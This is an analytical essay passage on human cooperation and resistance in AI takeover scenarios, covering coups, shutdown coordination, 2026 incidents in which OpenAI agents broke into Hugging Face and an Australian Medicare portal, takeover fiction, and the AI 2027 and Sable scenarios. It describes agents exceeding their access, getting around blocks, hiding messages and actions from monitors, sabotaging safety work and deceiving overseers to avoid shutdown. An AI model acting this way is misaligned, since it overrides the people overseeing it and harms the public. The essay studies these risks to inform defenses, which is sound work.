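These figures don't prove that nonviolence caused the higher success rate. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has already failed, which would make violence look less effective than it is. The two methods are also hard to separate. In 2018, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots by unarmed crowds were associated with political liberalization too. Success has since become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent ones.

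It is uncertain how much of this would apply to an AI. Stephan and Chenoweth note that a campaign may have less leverage when large differences in culture, religion or language separate it from its opponent. An AI could be more distant from protesters than any human government, and its drones would have no family ties to them. But its human helpers would have such ties, and a guard or technician working for it could change sides as a soldier can. The evidence is therefore most relevant to takeovers that depend heavily on people.

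### Machines in place of soldiers and officials

The report *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a human usurper's orders, so he would no longer need their cooperation. If AI replaced other workers too, strikes and civil disobedience might no longer stop him.

A coup leader might not have to replace a whole army. The report notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. In its fictional example, Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a US government AI project and secretly makes all its future systems loyal to himself. He later orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals can't override them.

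Replacing the other workers would be harder. As long as people repair the robots and run the power stations, they can walk out. The usurper could use his robots to force them back to work, but coerced workers are unreliable, so he would be safer if he no longer needed them.

The report's summary says that its threat models mostly apply "like-for-like" to AI takeover. That seems right once an AI controls the machines, since a robot can replace a striking worker whether it obeys a general or an AI. But an AI may have to gain that control differently. A president can order the army to buy robots that answer to him, while an AI that is hiding its goals has to hack the weapons, influence people's decision about whether to give it weapons, or wait until they do.

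A usurper's AIs might also refuse his orders. One reader of the summary suggested building AIs that understand their proper purpose well enough to resist people who try to subvert it. This could restore the check that human soldiers provide, but only if the AIs had good values. A misaligned AI could fill an army with copies of itself, which would probably share its goals.

Until robots can do all the essential work, a strike could defeat an AI even if it controlled the army. But workers who cut off the AI's electricity might also cut off power to hospitals and their own homes, so they would have to agree that the AI was dangerous enough to justify the harm.

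### Whether people could agree on a shutdown

Duncan Sabien, who wrote the MIRI essay about the two investment firms, doubts that people would reach such an agreement in time. He accepts that they could physically turn off servers and power grids, but calls "we can just shut it down" a "fabricated option". He argues that many governments and companies would have to act together in an emergency shutdown, and that they would do so only if they all believed in the threat. Yet there is no authority that the political left and right, or the United States, Europe, Russia and China, would all trust. The expense would also create organized opposition, and even a minority could ruin a plan that needed everyone's cooperation.

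To show the possible harm, Sabien cites the 2003 blackout in New York and elsewhere, which affected about 50 million people and killed as many as 90. He also cites the 2021 power failures in Texas and puts the deaths there at about 700, although the state's official count was 246. He adds that advanced AI has nothing like an off switch. It isn't clear what would happen if the president ordered every AI company to shut down tomorrow.

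Sabien's historical example is a tribute to Thomas Edison, who died in October 1931. In his account, the US government considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes. Critics complained about the danger and tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity, and the plan shrank to a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

President Herbert Hoover gave a simpler explanation at the time. In *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, Hoover (1931) rejected the power cut as a "great peril to life" because fire protection, water supplies, elevators and hospitals all needed electricity. He did not mention lost productivity. He instead asked people to turn off their lights for a minute the following evening, and households across the country did so, according to American Heritage's *Greatest Inventor Dies*.

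The episode is therefore good evidence that the country depended on electricity, but poor evidence that people can't coordinate. By 1931, even a short interruption in power could kill people. Yet many people acted together at a day's notice, though turning off their lights was voluntary and required almost no sacrifice.

People have also acted together quickly when doing so required large sacrifices. On September 11, 2001, US aviation authorities ordered all civilian aircraft to land, and about 4,500 landed within roughly three hours. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, the second such crash in five months, China grounded the model the next day and the United States followed on March 13. By early April 2020, governments had told about half of humanity to stay at home because of COVID-19, around two months after the World Health Organization declared an international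 emergency.

These cases suggest that Sabien is too pessimistic about fast action in general, but each was in some way easier than an AI shutdown. In 2001, one agency had the authority to close the airspace, and everyone could see the attacks on television. In 2019, regulators could act separately, because grounding the planes in China protected passengers there even while the model flew elsewhere. The pandemic is the closest comparison in scale and cost. But the virus couldn't argue against the lockdowns or pay anyone to break them, and compliance still weakened over time.

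A partial shutdown would be less useful than a partial grounding if the AI could move to servers that were still on. Suppose 20 countries have data centers that could run it, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of joining the shutdown. The chance that all 20 would join is only about 36 percent. But if the AI hadn't yet left its developer's computers, the developer could shut it down without other countries' cooperation. Sabien's argument is therefore much stronger against a late, general shutdown than against an early, local one.

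### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach

Two incidents in 2026 tested how quickly people could notice and stop AI agents, and both involved OpenAI. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the software platform Hugging Face to look for solutions. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of the warnings:

- **Around May 26:** an internal team saw an agent using a software storage service as a message board, as well as unauthorized internet access.
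- **June 27:** a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **July 5:** responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the storage service. OpenAI took the compromised service offline and blocked the known weaknesses, but resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

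Agents were back on the public internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Its staff had therefore completed the first step more than once without agreeing on what they were seeing.

Hugging Face recognized that AI agents were attacking it but didn't know whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to detect the break-in and then analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A shutdown of all AI would also have deprived the staff of this help.

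The other incident happened earlier but took much longer to discover. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. After meeting several blocks, the agent "found a way around", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

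| Event in 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain unauthorized access | July 8 (internet), July 11–13 (Hugging Face) | June 19 in Australia, June 18 in the US |
| OpenAI's staff discover it | July 19–20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| The public learns of it | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | September 24 |
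| OpenAI or the government contains it | From July 20 | September 15 |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian response from emails and text messages released in November. OpenAI reported the breach to a public inbox for cybersecurity tips. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on September 15, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until September 19, partly because officials had rated the impact as low.

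OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the portal was removed five days later. Earlier detection could therefore have saved months, compared with the few days a faster government response could have saved. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government is investigating why its own systems missed the breach.

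OpenAI appears to have learned from this. After documenting the Medicare breach, it waited almost a month before disclosing it because it wanted to establish more facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

Australia set up a task force and began considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the government still wanted American AI companies to invest there. A government can therefore object strongly to a breach without wanting to slow AI development.

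By July 25, OpenAI had also halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

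That pause is evidence that a company can interrupt valuable work without an international agreement. It is much less informative about a general shutdown, because OpenAI controlled the training and could restart it within weeks. Outside evaluators also found problems that OpenAI's staff had missed. On October 22, METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research described an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

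### Contained incidents and hidden opponents

Neither break-in tested people against an AI that was trying to take power. The Hugging Face agents were looking for test answers, and they left messages and stolen credentials that investigators could use to reconstruct what happened. An AI planning a takeover would have more reason to destroy such evidence. It might also wait until it had copies on computers its developer couldn't reach.

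OpenAI had trouble stopping all the activity even on its own computers. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family behind the attack, but they then found another version, which they shut down on July 29. On July 19, agents running on a different model had used keys and code left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. Stopping one system may therefore not be enough if others can use what it leaves behind.

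People also gave up little by resisting. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products, and Australia lost access only to an old statistics portal. Neither case shows whether people would accept blackouts or deaths to stop an AI. Known incidents are a biased sample, like the exposed conspiracies that Grimes studied. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, much of which might have stayed unknown without the review that followed the July attack.

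These cases could also make people look weaker than they would be in an emergency. Officials who rated a leak of statistics as low impact would presumably move faster after an attack that killed people, as the aviation authorities did in 2001. But a stronger response helps only if people know which system to stop, and a hidden AI might keep them from finding out.

No one is known to have taken the agents' side in either incident. The staff who let the test continue on June 27 apparently made an honest mistake. An AI that could deceive, bribe or threaten the person on call might get the same decision each time an alert went off.

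## Human collaborators in fiction, from Colossus to Daemon

Novels and films about machines taking power are useful as a record of what their writers assumed about people, though they can't show how people would really behave. The writer of a scenario can simply say that an AI "recruits allies", but a novelist has to decide who the allies are and what they want.

### Colossus and the people who armed it

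In *Colossus* (1966), by the British writer D. F. Jones, Charles Forbin's team builds a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control the nuclear missiles of a future United States of North America. Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President is eager to be rid of the burden. His government makes the transfer of control irreversible because it expects the world to be safer with the missiles under an unemotional computer that nobody can tamper with. The most important help Colossus gets is that people willingly give it this power before anyone knows it has plans of its own, so it never has to steal or build a weapon.

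Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and both governments let the machines communicate. When their exchanges become too fast and too advanced to follow, the two leaders cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to shoot it down until the link is restored. The leaders give in, but thousands of people still die.

After that, people under threat do what the computers can't. Colossus can launch missiles and watch Forbin through cameras, but it can't kill one particular scientist or put up a building. Soviet agents execute Guardian's chief designer on the machines' orders. Colossus also tells Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight and evicts the people who live there.

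The resistance comes from the same experts. Forbin pretends to have an affair with his colleague Cleo Markham so that they can pass messages in private, and technicians begin disabling warheads during routine maintenance. Jones plausibly assumes that coerced helpers will sabotage the work when they can, but he also has Colossus watch them closely enough to notice. It detonates a warhead that someone has tampered with and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles as punishment.

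The film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), gives officials a larger part in hiding the danger. When an American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town, the Soviet government blames a meteorite and the Americans invent a failed missile test. Officials on both sides help Colossus without being told to, because neither public can resist a threat that its leaders are concealing.

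### The Sect and the Fellowship

In Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, people no longer obey Colossus only out of fear. The computer has abolished war and poverty, and a growing movement called the Sect worships it as a god. Sect members arrest Cleo, now Forbin's wife, for plotting against it. Forbin despises the worship but has accepted the computer's rule and works as its Director of Staff.

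The Sect becomes powerful only after Colossus has won, so its faith helps keep the machine in power but didn't put it there. Anthony Levandowski's church, by contrast, hoped to prepare for an AI god that didn't yet exist.

The secret opposition, the Fellowship, succeeds because it has insiders. Its leader, Edward Blake, manages the information fed into Colossus. Forbin joins after Blake tells him how Colossus is treating Cleo in captivity. Forbin collects a mathematical problem designed to destroy the computer, Blake enters it, and Colossus breaks down.

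But the problem came from the Martians, who reveal in the third book, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), that they wanted Colossus out of the way so that they could take half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. The Fellowship's members had therefore been deceived into helping another power. Blake, meanwhile, tries to seize control of the world as soon as the computer fails. Jones seems to have thought that people could bring down a machine like Colossus only with help from something even more capable.

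### How the Daemon recruits people

Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* (2006) begins with a much weaker machine. Matthew Sobol, a dying game designer, leaves behind a program that starts when it finds his obituary online. In an interview reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, Suarez describes the program as essentially a logic tree, or branching set of instructions. Its initial goals are to infect company networks, find human followers through consumer data and social networks, and manage what they do.

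The Daemon sets a task, offers a reward or makes a threat, and then scans the news to check whether someone has done it. Suarez says that it never understands the events it monitors and relies on its followers to be its "eyes and ears". A "superbrilliant" program would not need so many people, although Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* uses that word for the Daemon. Saffo (2008), in *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"*, summarizes an earlier talk in which Suarez said that the takeover already under way comes from simple bots, not from strong AI.

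The helpers in the two novels have very different reasons for taking part.

| Helper | What they do for the Daemon | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Pavlos and Chopra Singh, programmers | Write some of its code | They don't know what it is for |
| Brian Gragg, identity thief and gamer | Becomes its most powerful fighter | Power |
| Charles Mosely, prisoner | Kills people it has chosen | Freedom, and safety for his son |
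| Anji Anderson, sacked reporter | Spreads its propaganda | A better career |
| Company executives | Keep quiet about the infection | It threatens to erase their data |
| Jenna Fossen, farmer's daughter | Recruits her father | Protection from a lawsuit, and hope for her town |

The Daemon kills Pavlos and Singh once their work is done. One of Sobol's games has a hidden level that tests players' skill, and the Daemon finds Gragg through it. Fourmilab's review quotes an investigator in the novel: "It doesn't hack systems. It hacks society."

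Followers communicate through a private network, the Darknet, which ranks each of them on a scale of 200 levels. Higher ranks bring more power, and special glasses show everyone's reputation. Real AI employers have trouble checking work they can't see, and Suarez's answer is to have members rate one another while the Daemon counts the votes. This is only partly convincing, because members could trade good ratings or vote for something popular but false. High-ranking members also set tasks of their own, so human judgment gradually takes over from Sobol's instructions.

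Government investigators eventually conclude that the Daemon is real and has framed a detective, Peter Sebeck, for its crimes. Officials still go ahead with his execution and tell the public the Daemon was a hoax, partly to protect the companies it has infected. Sebeck survives only because the Daemon fakes his death.

### From hired hands to believers

The early recruits are mostly misfits and criminals. In the sequel, *Freedom™* (2010), millions of ordinary people join them, attracted by self-sufficient towns with their own farms, workshops and power supplies. Machine Vision UiB notes that the Daemon is dangerous and violent in the first book but helps its recruits build a fairer society in the second. Myth may be part of the attraction. Giguère's *A New Hegemonic Hope* quotes a character who explains that Sobol based his games on myths because "they have a hold upon us".

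Some people join to change the network from inside. Jon Ross, a hacker who once helped the government fight the Daemon, becomes a member because he fears both the existing authorities and followers like Gragg. His hope is partly justified. When Gragg attacks civilians as well as soldiers, other members give him many bad ratings. An avatar that the community modeled on a dead FBI agent then tries to talk him into stopping and, when he refuses, demotes him from level 56 to level 10.

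The main armed opposition comes from private security forces and wealthy financiers. Their leaders want to use the crisis to take control themselves, and their soldiers attack towns that have joined the network. Suarez therefore makes resistance look worse than cooperation. At the end, Sebeck decides that the Daemon isn't a threat. By then the story may no longer count as an AI takeover under Clarke and Martin's definition, since the Daemon's followers endorse its goals and make many of the decisions.

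Jones and Suarez both use people to do what the plot requires but the machine can't. Colossus has superhuman intelligence and nuclear weapons but no robot workers, so it needs a few experts and officials who are too frightened to refuse. If Jones had given it an army of capable robots, Forbin's obedience would hardly have mattered. The Daemon has some automated vehicles, but its intelligence is so limited that it needs followers to interpret the world as well as act in it. It could have managed with far fewer people if it were as intelligent as Colossus.

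### Neuromancer, Person of Interest and Clippy

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute wants to merge with another AI, but its designers have made it unable to learn the password that would remove its restrictions. It needs people to break into its owners' home and get someone to speak the password. Wintermute both hires and coerces one of them, the hacker Case, who has nerve damage that keeps him from working. It arranges a cure but also has sacs of toxin placed in his arteries, which will undo the cure unless he finishes the job in time.

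The Turing police, whose job is to stop AIs from exceeding their limits, arrest Case, and one of them accuses him of not caring about his own species. Wintermute kills the officers, and the merger succeeds. More intelligence alone would not have given Wintermute the password, because its designers had put that knowledge out of its reach.

In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), a former British spy named John Greer willingly helps an AI called Samaritan because he thinks people govern themselves so badly that it should govern them. Samaritan needs access to the US government's surveillance feeds. In the 2014 episode "Deus Ex Machina", Greer gets officials to grant it by exploiting a bombing blamed on Vigilance, a group that violently opposes surveillance. Greer's company had secretly created Vigilance, so its members were unknowingly helping to expand the surveillance they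 opposed. The officials want protection from terrorism and don't share Greer's beliefs. Other characters eventually defeat Samaritan, but only with the help of a rival AI.

Human help matters much less in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. An AI that comes to identify with "Clippy", an evil AI it has read about, escapes from a research company and steals several hundred million dollars by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency. It rents computers through human go-betweens, fools sales staff with fake video calls, blackmails people and pays some users to hack themselves. But it decides against running a legitimate business because working with humans would be too slow. Within days it has broken into about a billion devices, and its later plans rely on tiny machines instead of human workers.

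Resistance fails at the third of the five steps described earlier, deciding who has the authority to act. A powerful AI at a national laboratory detects the danger and advises its overseers to press "the big red button". The middle managers who read the message aren't allowed to press it, so they rerun the analysis to rule out a false alarm. Clippy uses hacked drones to destroy the laboratory's computer before they finish. When people finally shut down parts of the internet, some governments treat the shutdown as a Western act of war and try to break through it.

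### The warning against fictional evidence

None of these plots makes its events more likely. Yudkowsky gave the best-known warning about this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to his 2003 talk. Yudkowsky complained that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He said they treated these stories like cases from history, even though they didn't believe them.

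Yudkowsky's main argument is that "stories don't use probability distributions". A forecaster can say that an AI might use any of several methods, or that nobody knows, but a novelist has to choose one and add details. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If a plot depended on ten independent details that were each 70 percent likely, the chance of all ten being true would be only about 3 percent. He also objects that starting with *The Matrix* makes people think of a long war between two sides, after which they may never consider other possibilities.

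In his interview, Suarez said he wrote scenes in which the Daemon made errors or left followers stuck in hopeless loops. He thought these failures were accurate but cut them because they distracted from the story. A reader who took the finished novel as evidence would therefore overestimate how well a simple program could manage people. The cut scenes showed the kind of friction that Elkus says takeover stories leave out.

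A plot also needs recognizable characters who make visible choices. Forbin agrees to link the two computers, and Case takes the job. A real AI might instead benefit from a thousand managers who each approve slightly more automation, but few readers would find them interesting as characters. A story usually needs a resistance with some chance of winning as well. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that sudden human extinction without warning, though perhaps much more probable than a heroic victory over robots, "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Fiction may therefore exaggerate both how much human collaborators would matter and how much their opponents could do.

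Safety researchers have engaged more directly with Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* than with the older novels. Gwern wrote the story for readers who follow AI research and, according to the copy on the forum LessWrong, first posted it as a reply in a discussion thread. One reader asked why slightly less advanced systems in the same fictional world hadn't already taken over. *Colossus* and *Daemon* seem to have had much less influence on safety research, and Yudkowsky's essay mentions neither.

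Gwern presents the story as a way to stretch the reader's imagination, which is a reasonable use of fiction as long as the possibilities it suggests are then argued for separately. The AI in the story skips that step and gives itself a 0.001 percent chance of being Clippy because people often write fiction about real things. The reward it imagines is so large that even this tiny chance begins to change what it does.

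## How the assumption changes plausibility, timing and defenses

Researchers also write takeover stories, usually as serious attempts to think about the future. Two of the most detailed date from 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, has two endings. In one, an AI kills nearly everyone after officials and executives openly give it most of its power. In Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable recruits people in secret.

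### A vote to keep the AI running

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs. In February 2027, China steals one of them, Agent-2, using the credentials of an insider, who may be friendly, coerced or unaware. The insider helps a government, not an AI, but the theft intensifies a race that people later give as their reason for not stopping. When the US government demands security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. The company loses some of the people most likely to resist.

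By September, Agent-4 is secretly working toward its own goals while running the company's cybersecurity. An older model finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up a joint committee of company leaders and officials, which hears both sides and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Those in favor argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading company is only two months behind.

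Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. Senior officials come to rely on it for hours every day. It trades favors between politicians, and might blackmail a stubborn official if it were sure of getting away with it. AI 2027 avoids assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

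In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. The two AIs have agreed to support each other against people. Workers attracted by high salaries build factories in special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs them through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace both AIs with a supposedly neutral successor, which inherits their goals. It kills most people with biological weapons in mid-2030.

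Hardly anyone in this story knowingly helps an AI seize power. The factory workers have little reason to suspect anything, but the six committee members have heard the safety team's arguments. By Lepora and Goodin's standard, the members need to justify their actions, although their fear of China may be a partial defense.

### Sable's recruits and workers

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a scenario in which a company called Galvanic tests an AI, Sable, on mathematical problems overnight, using 200,000 chips. Sable expects the engineers to train it further on whatever thinking produced its answers, so it repeats thoughts that it wants future copies to have. The engineers unknowingly reinforce those thoughts and release Sable to corporate customers. Galvanic's staff therefore become Sable's first helpers just by doing their jobs.

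Sable's copies steal the model's files, perhaps by exploiting corporate spies, and obtain 2,000 chips through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverting company servers. Sable then secretly replaces a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release publicly. Over the next two months, it befriends isolated people, runs social media accounts through human proxies and scams vulnerable people. It also earns money as a remote freelancer, using computer-generated video in job interviews. A human intermediary helps it put advanced robots in a remote barn. To get access to laboratories, it bribes researchers, funds questionable foreign labs and promotes software and robots that would let an AI do the lab work.

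Sable still cannot reach some rival AI projects, which run on isolated military networks. It aims to weaken human control but needs people to run the infrastructure it depends on. It therefore designs a virus that causes 12 types of cancer about a month after a mild illness, which would let it choose whom to save. The virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco. The researcher responsible says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested, but the logs show that the AI repeatedly warned him against it. One of the accidents that led to the escape involves neighbors playing bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult.

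People then devote every suitable chip in the world to Sable's smaller model, because it can propose a cure for a patient after an hour's analysis. Sotala lists desperation as one reason people might release an AI, and in this scenario Sable causes the desperation. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead and the shortage of workers has ended resistance to automation. Robots replace more people as the cancers return. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable learns how to redesign itself and becomes superintelligent. It no longer needs workers, and humanity dies out.

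A 40-minute video version of the Sable scenario drops some of the AI's unusual abilities, such as reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video's makers wanted a simpler story and an AI closer to present models. They think more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. That answers an objection to Sable's design but isn't evidence that people would behave as the plot requires.

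### Seven scenarios compared

The table compares the two stories with five scenarios from earlier sections. The numbers of people are rough estimates, since most authors give none.

| Scenario | Help it needs | How many people | What they know | Resistance it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden superintelligence | Someone builds it and may release it | One development team | They are building an AI, but they don't know its goals | Too slow to matter |
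| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Society keeps automating | Millions, almost all replaceable | Many sense that something is wrong | Badly directed reforms; states that slow down fall behind |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Society keeps automating despite failures | Millions, with some sympathizers | The general danger, but not its scale | Too late to recover |
| Karnofsky's protected base | Allies who rent servers and buy property, unless the AI finds another route | A few at first | Some know, others don't | Governments might attack, but don't notice in time |
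| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Firms, states and consumers replace human work | Most of society | They are using AI, but few foresee the combined effect | Weakens as people lose influence |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Permission to continue, officials' trust and factory labor | Six voters, senior officials and many workers | The voters know the warnings; most others trust the AI | Strong in October 2027, then fades |
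| Sable | Recruits for money, computing and laboratories; workers until robots replace them | Perhaps dozens of recruits and much of the workforce | Almost nobody knows the plan | People fight the disease, not the AI |

None of the seven scenarios needs a large movement of willing allies. Four depend mainly on people giving AI work or authority and not taking it back, so evidence about delegation is more useful for assessing them than evidence about traitors. Karnofsky's base and the Sable story depend more on recruitment.

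Part 2 of *What failure looks like* mentions sympathizers only in passing, saying that the final breakdown might resemble an ordinary conflict because many people would probably side with the AIs. One reader objected that Christiano's wording could make people overlook the military side of his scenarios. The reader thought that every capable army would be robotic by the time of an open conflict, and that humanity could not fight back even if united. If so, human disunity would matter before the conflict, when people decide whether to build those armies.

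### When help makes a story more or less likely

Help can be an extra route to success or a condition for it. Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of completing a plan alone, and a technician who could complete it instead has a 50 percent chance of agreeing. If either is enough and the two chances are independent, the plan's chance of success is

1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60 percent.

Now suppose the technician has to open a door before the AI can do its part. The chance is then

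0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent.

The same technician triples the plan's chance of success in the first case and halves it in the second. Treating help as a bonus is therefore a mistake when the scenario can't happen without it. If a plan needs a bribed guard, a trusting general and a devoted engineer, each of them is another way for it to fail, though a reader may feel that so much help makes the AI's victory likely.

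Most stories contain both required steps and alternative routes to them. SuperSummary describes several ways for Sable to steal its files, get chips and enter laboratories, but Sable still has to do all of these things. If a plan has four such steps, each with one route that has a 40 percent chance of working, it succeeds 2.6 percent of the time. Having three independent routes per step, each with the same chance, raises that to 38 percent. But the routes may not be independent. If one researcher reports a bribe and investigators trace it to Sable, they may close the other routes too.

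The takeover ending of *AI 2027* depends on the committee vote. In the other ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. But not every takeover would depend on such a vote. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same project, gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind. In such a world, one company could stop its AI while another carried on.

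Christiano accepts in *What failure looks like* that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". His broader claim can still be true, because it doesn't depend on one sequence of events.

Soares and Yudkowsky call only the ending of the Sable story a prediction. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human, who can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make. But a strong player can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen, and an AI that needs people to run its power stations also starts with a handicap. The comparison is most convincing for an AI that no longer depends on people in this way.

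### Earlier control and a later attack

Human helpers can bring a takeover forward because the AI doesn't need to have every necessary ability itself. Suppose a plan requires hacking, persuasion and laboratory work, which AI will master in 2028, 2029 and 2035 respectively. An AI working alone couldn't carry out the plan before 2035, but if it could persuade technicians to do the laboratory work, it could begin in 2029.

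The AI might not attack anyone then, because it would still need people to run the power stations. If robots couldn't do that work until 2040, the AI could control the most important decisions for 11 years before openly attacking people. These dates are invented, but they show why a takeover can come long before an attack.

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control, two and a half years before the AI kills people. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup that month, but people could probably still switch it off. Its successor later becomes strong enough to overpower humanity but waits, because more power makes success more certain. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 2030 as the earliest date for a misaligned AI to move against people, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without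 them.

In part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. The breakdown then probably comes during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, and more automation brings it closer. He also warns that if people fix small failures quickly, there may never be a medium-sized disaster to prompt a larger response.

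An AI that depends on people might still attack them. Sable releases its virus within about a year, long before it can do without workers, because it has found a way to kill some and keep others alive, and because it is worried about rival AIs. An AI that expects a competitor to overtake it, or its developer to replace it, may have to act before it is ready.

Robots reduce both effects because they let an AI do physical work without recruiting anyone and remove its reason to keep people alive. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy in months, partly by converting car factories. As an intermediate step, they might coach unskilled workers. This would make recruitment easier because an AI would need fewer people with special training, though it would still need people with physical access to the right places.

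*AI 2027* is much less certain about dates than its title suggests. According to a note from November 2025, 2027 had been the forecast's single most likely year for AI that outperforms people at almost everything, but the median estimates were somewhat later. An update in July 2025 had already made one median a year and a half later. *AI 2027* also says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

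Those estimates rest mainly on trends in coding and AI research. For the human decisions, the authors drew on expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. A forecast could be right about when an AI like Agent-4 will exist but wrong about whether a committee would keep using it. SuperSummary reports that Soares and Yudkowsky also call their timing uncertain. They set the Sable story in the near future because something like it might happen soon.

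### Defenses for each kind of help

A measure that stops one kind of help may do nothing about another. The table matches the main measures to the helpers they address.

| Kind of help | Measure | What it can stop | Main cost | Value if the AI needs nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | Identity checks for payments and computing | Front companies and anonymous clients | Delay and loss of privacy | Some, if the AI still rents computers |
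| Deceived | Confirmation by a second channel | Forged orders and false identities | A few minutes per request | Almost none |
| Coerced | Safe reporting | Threats that depend on a secret | Leniency for some misconduct | None |
| Willing insider | Joint authorization | One person acting alone | Staff time and slower emergencies | Some, if the AI can't hack the lock |
| Attached user | Limits on companion design | Requests that exploit affection | Less freedom and companionship | None |
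| Willing delegation | Retained human skills | Dependence that makes shutdown too costly | Training and lost efficiency | High, while shutdown is possible |
| All kinds | Authority to shut systems down | Continued use after a warning | False alarms and lost income | High, until copies are out of reach |

Banks in most countries already have to check their customers' identities, but people often get around such checks. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. In nearly half the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they didn't ask for any. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers. An American who rented servers for an AI could have passed that check without lying.

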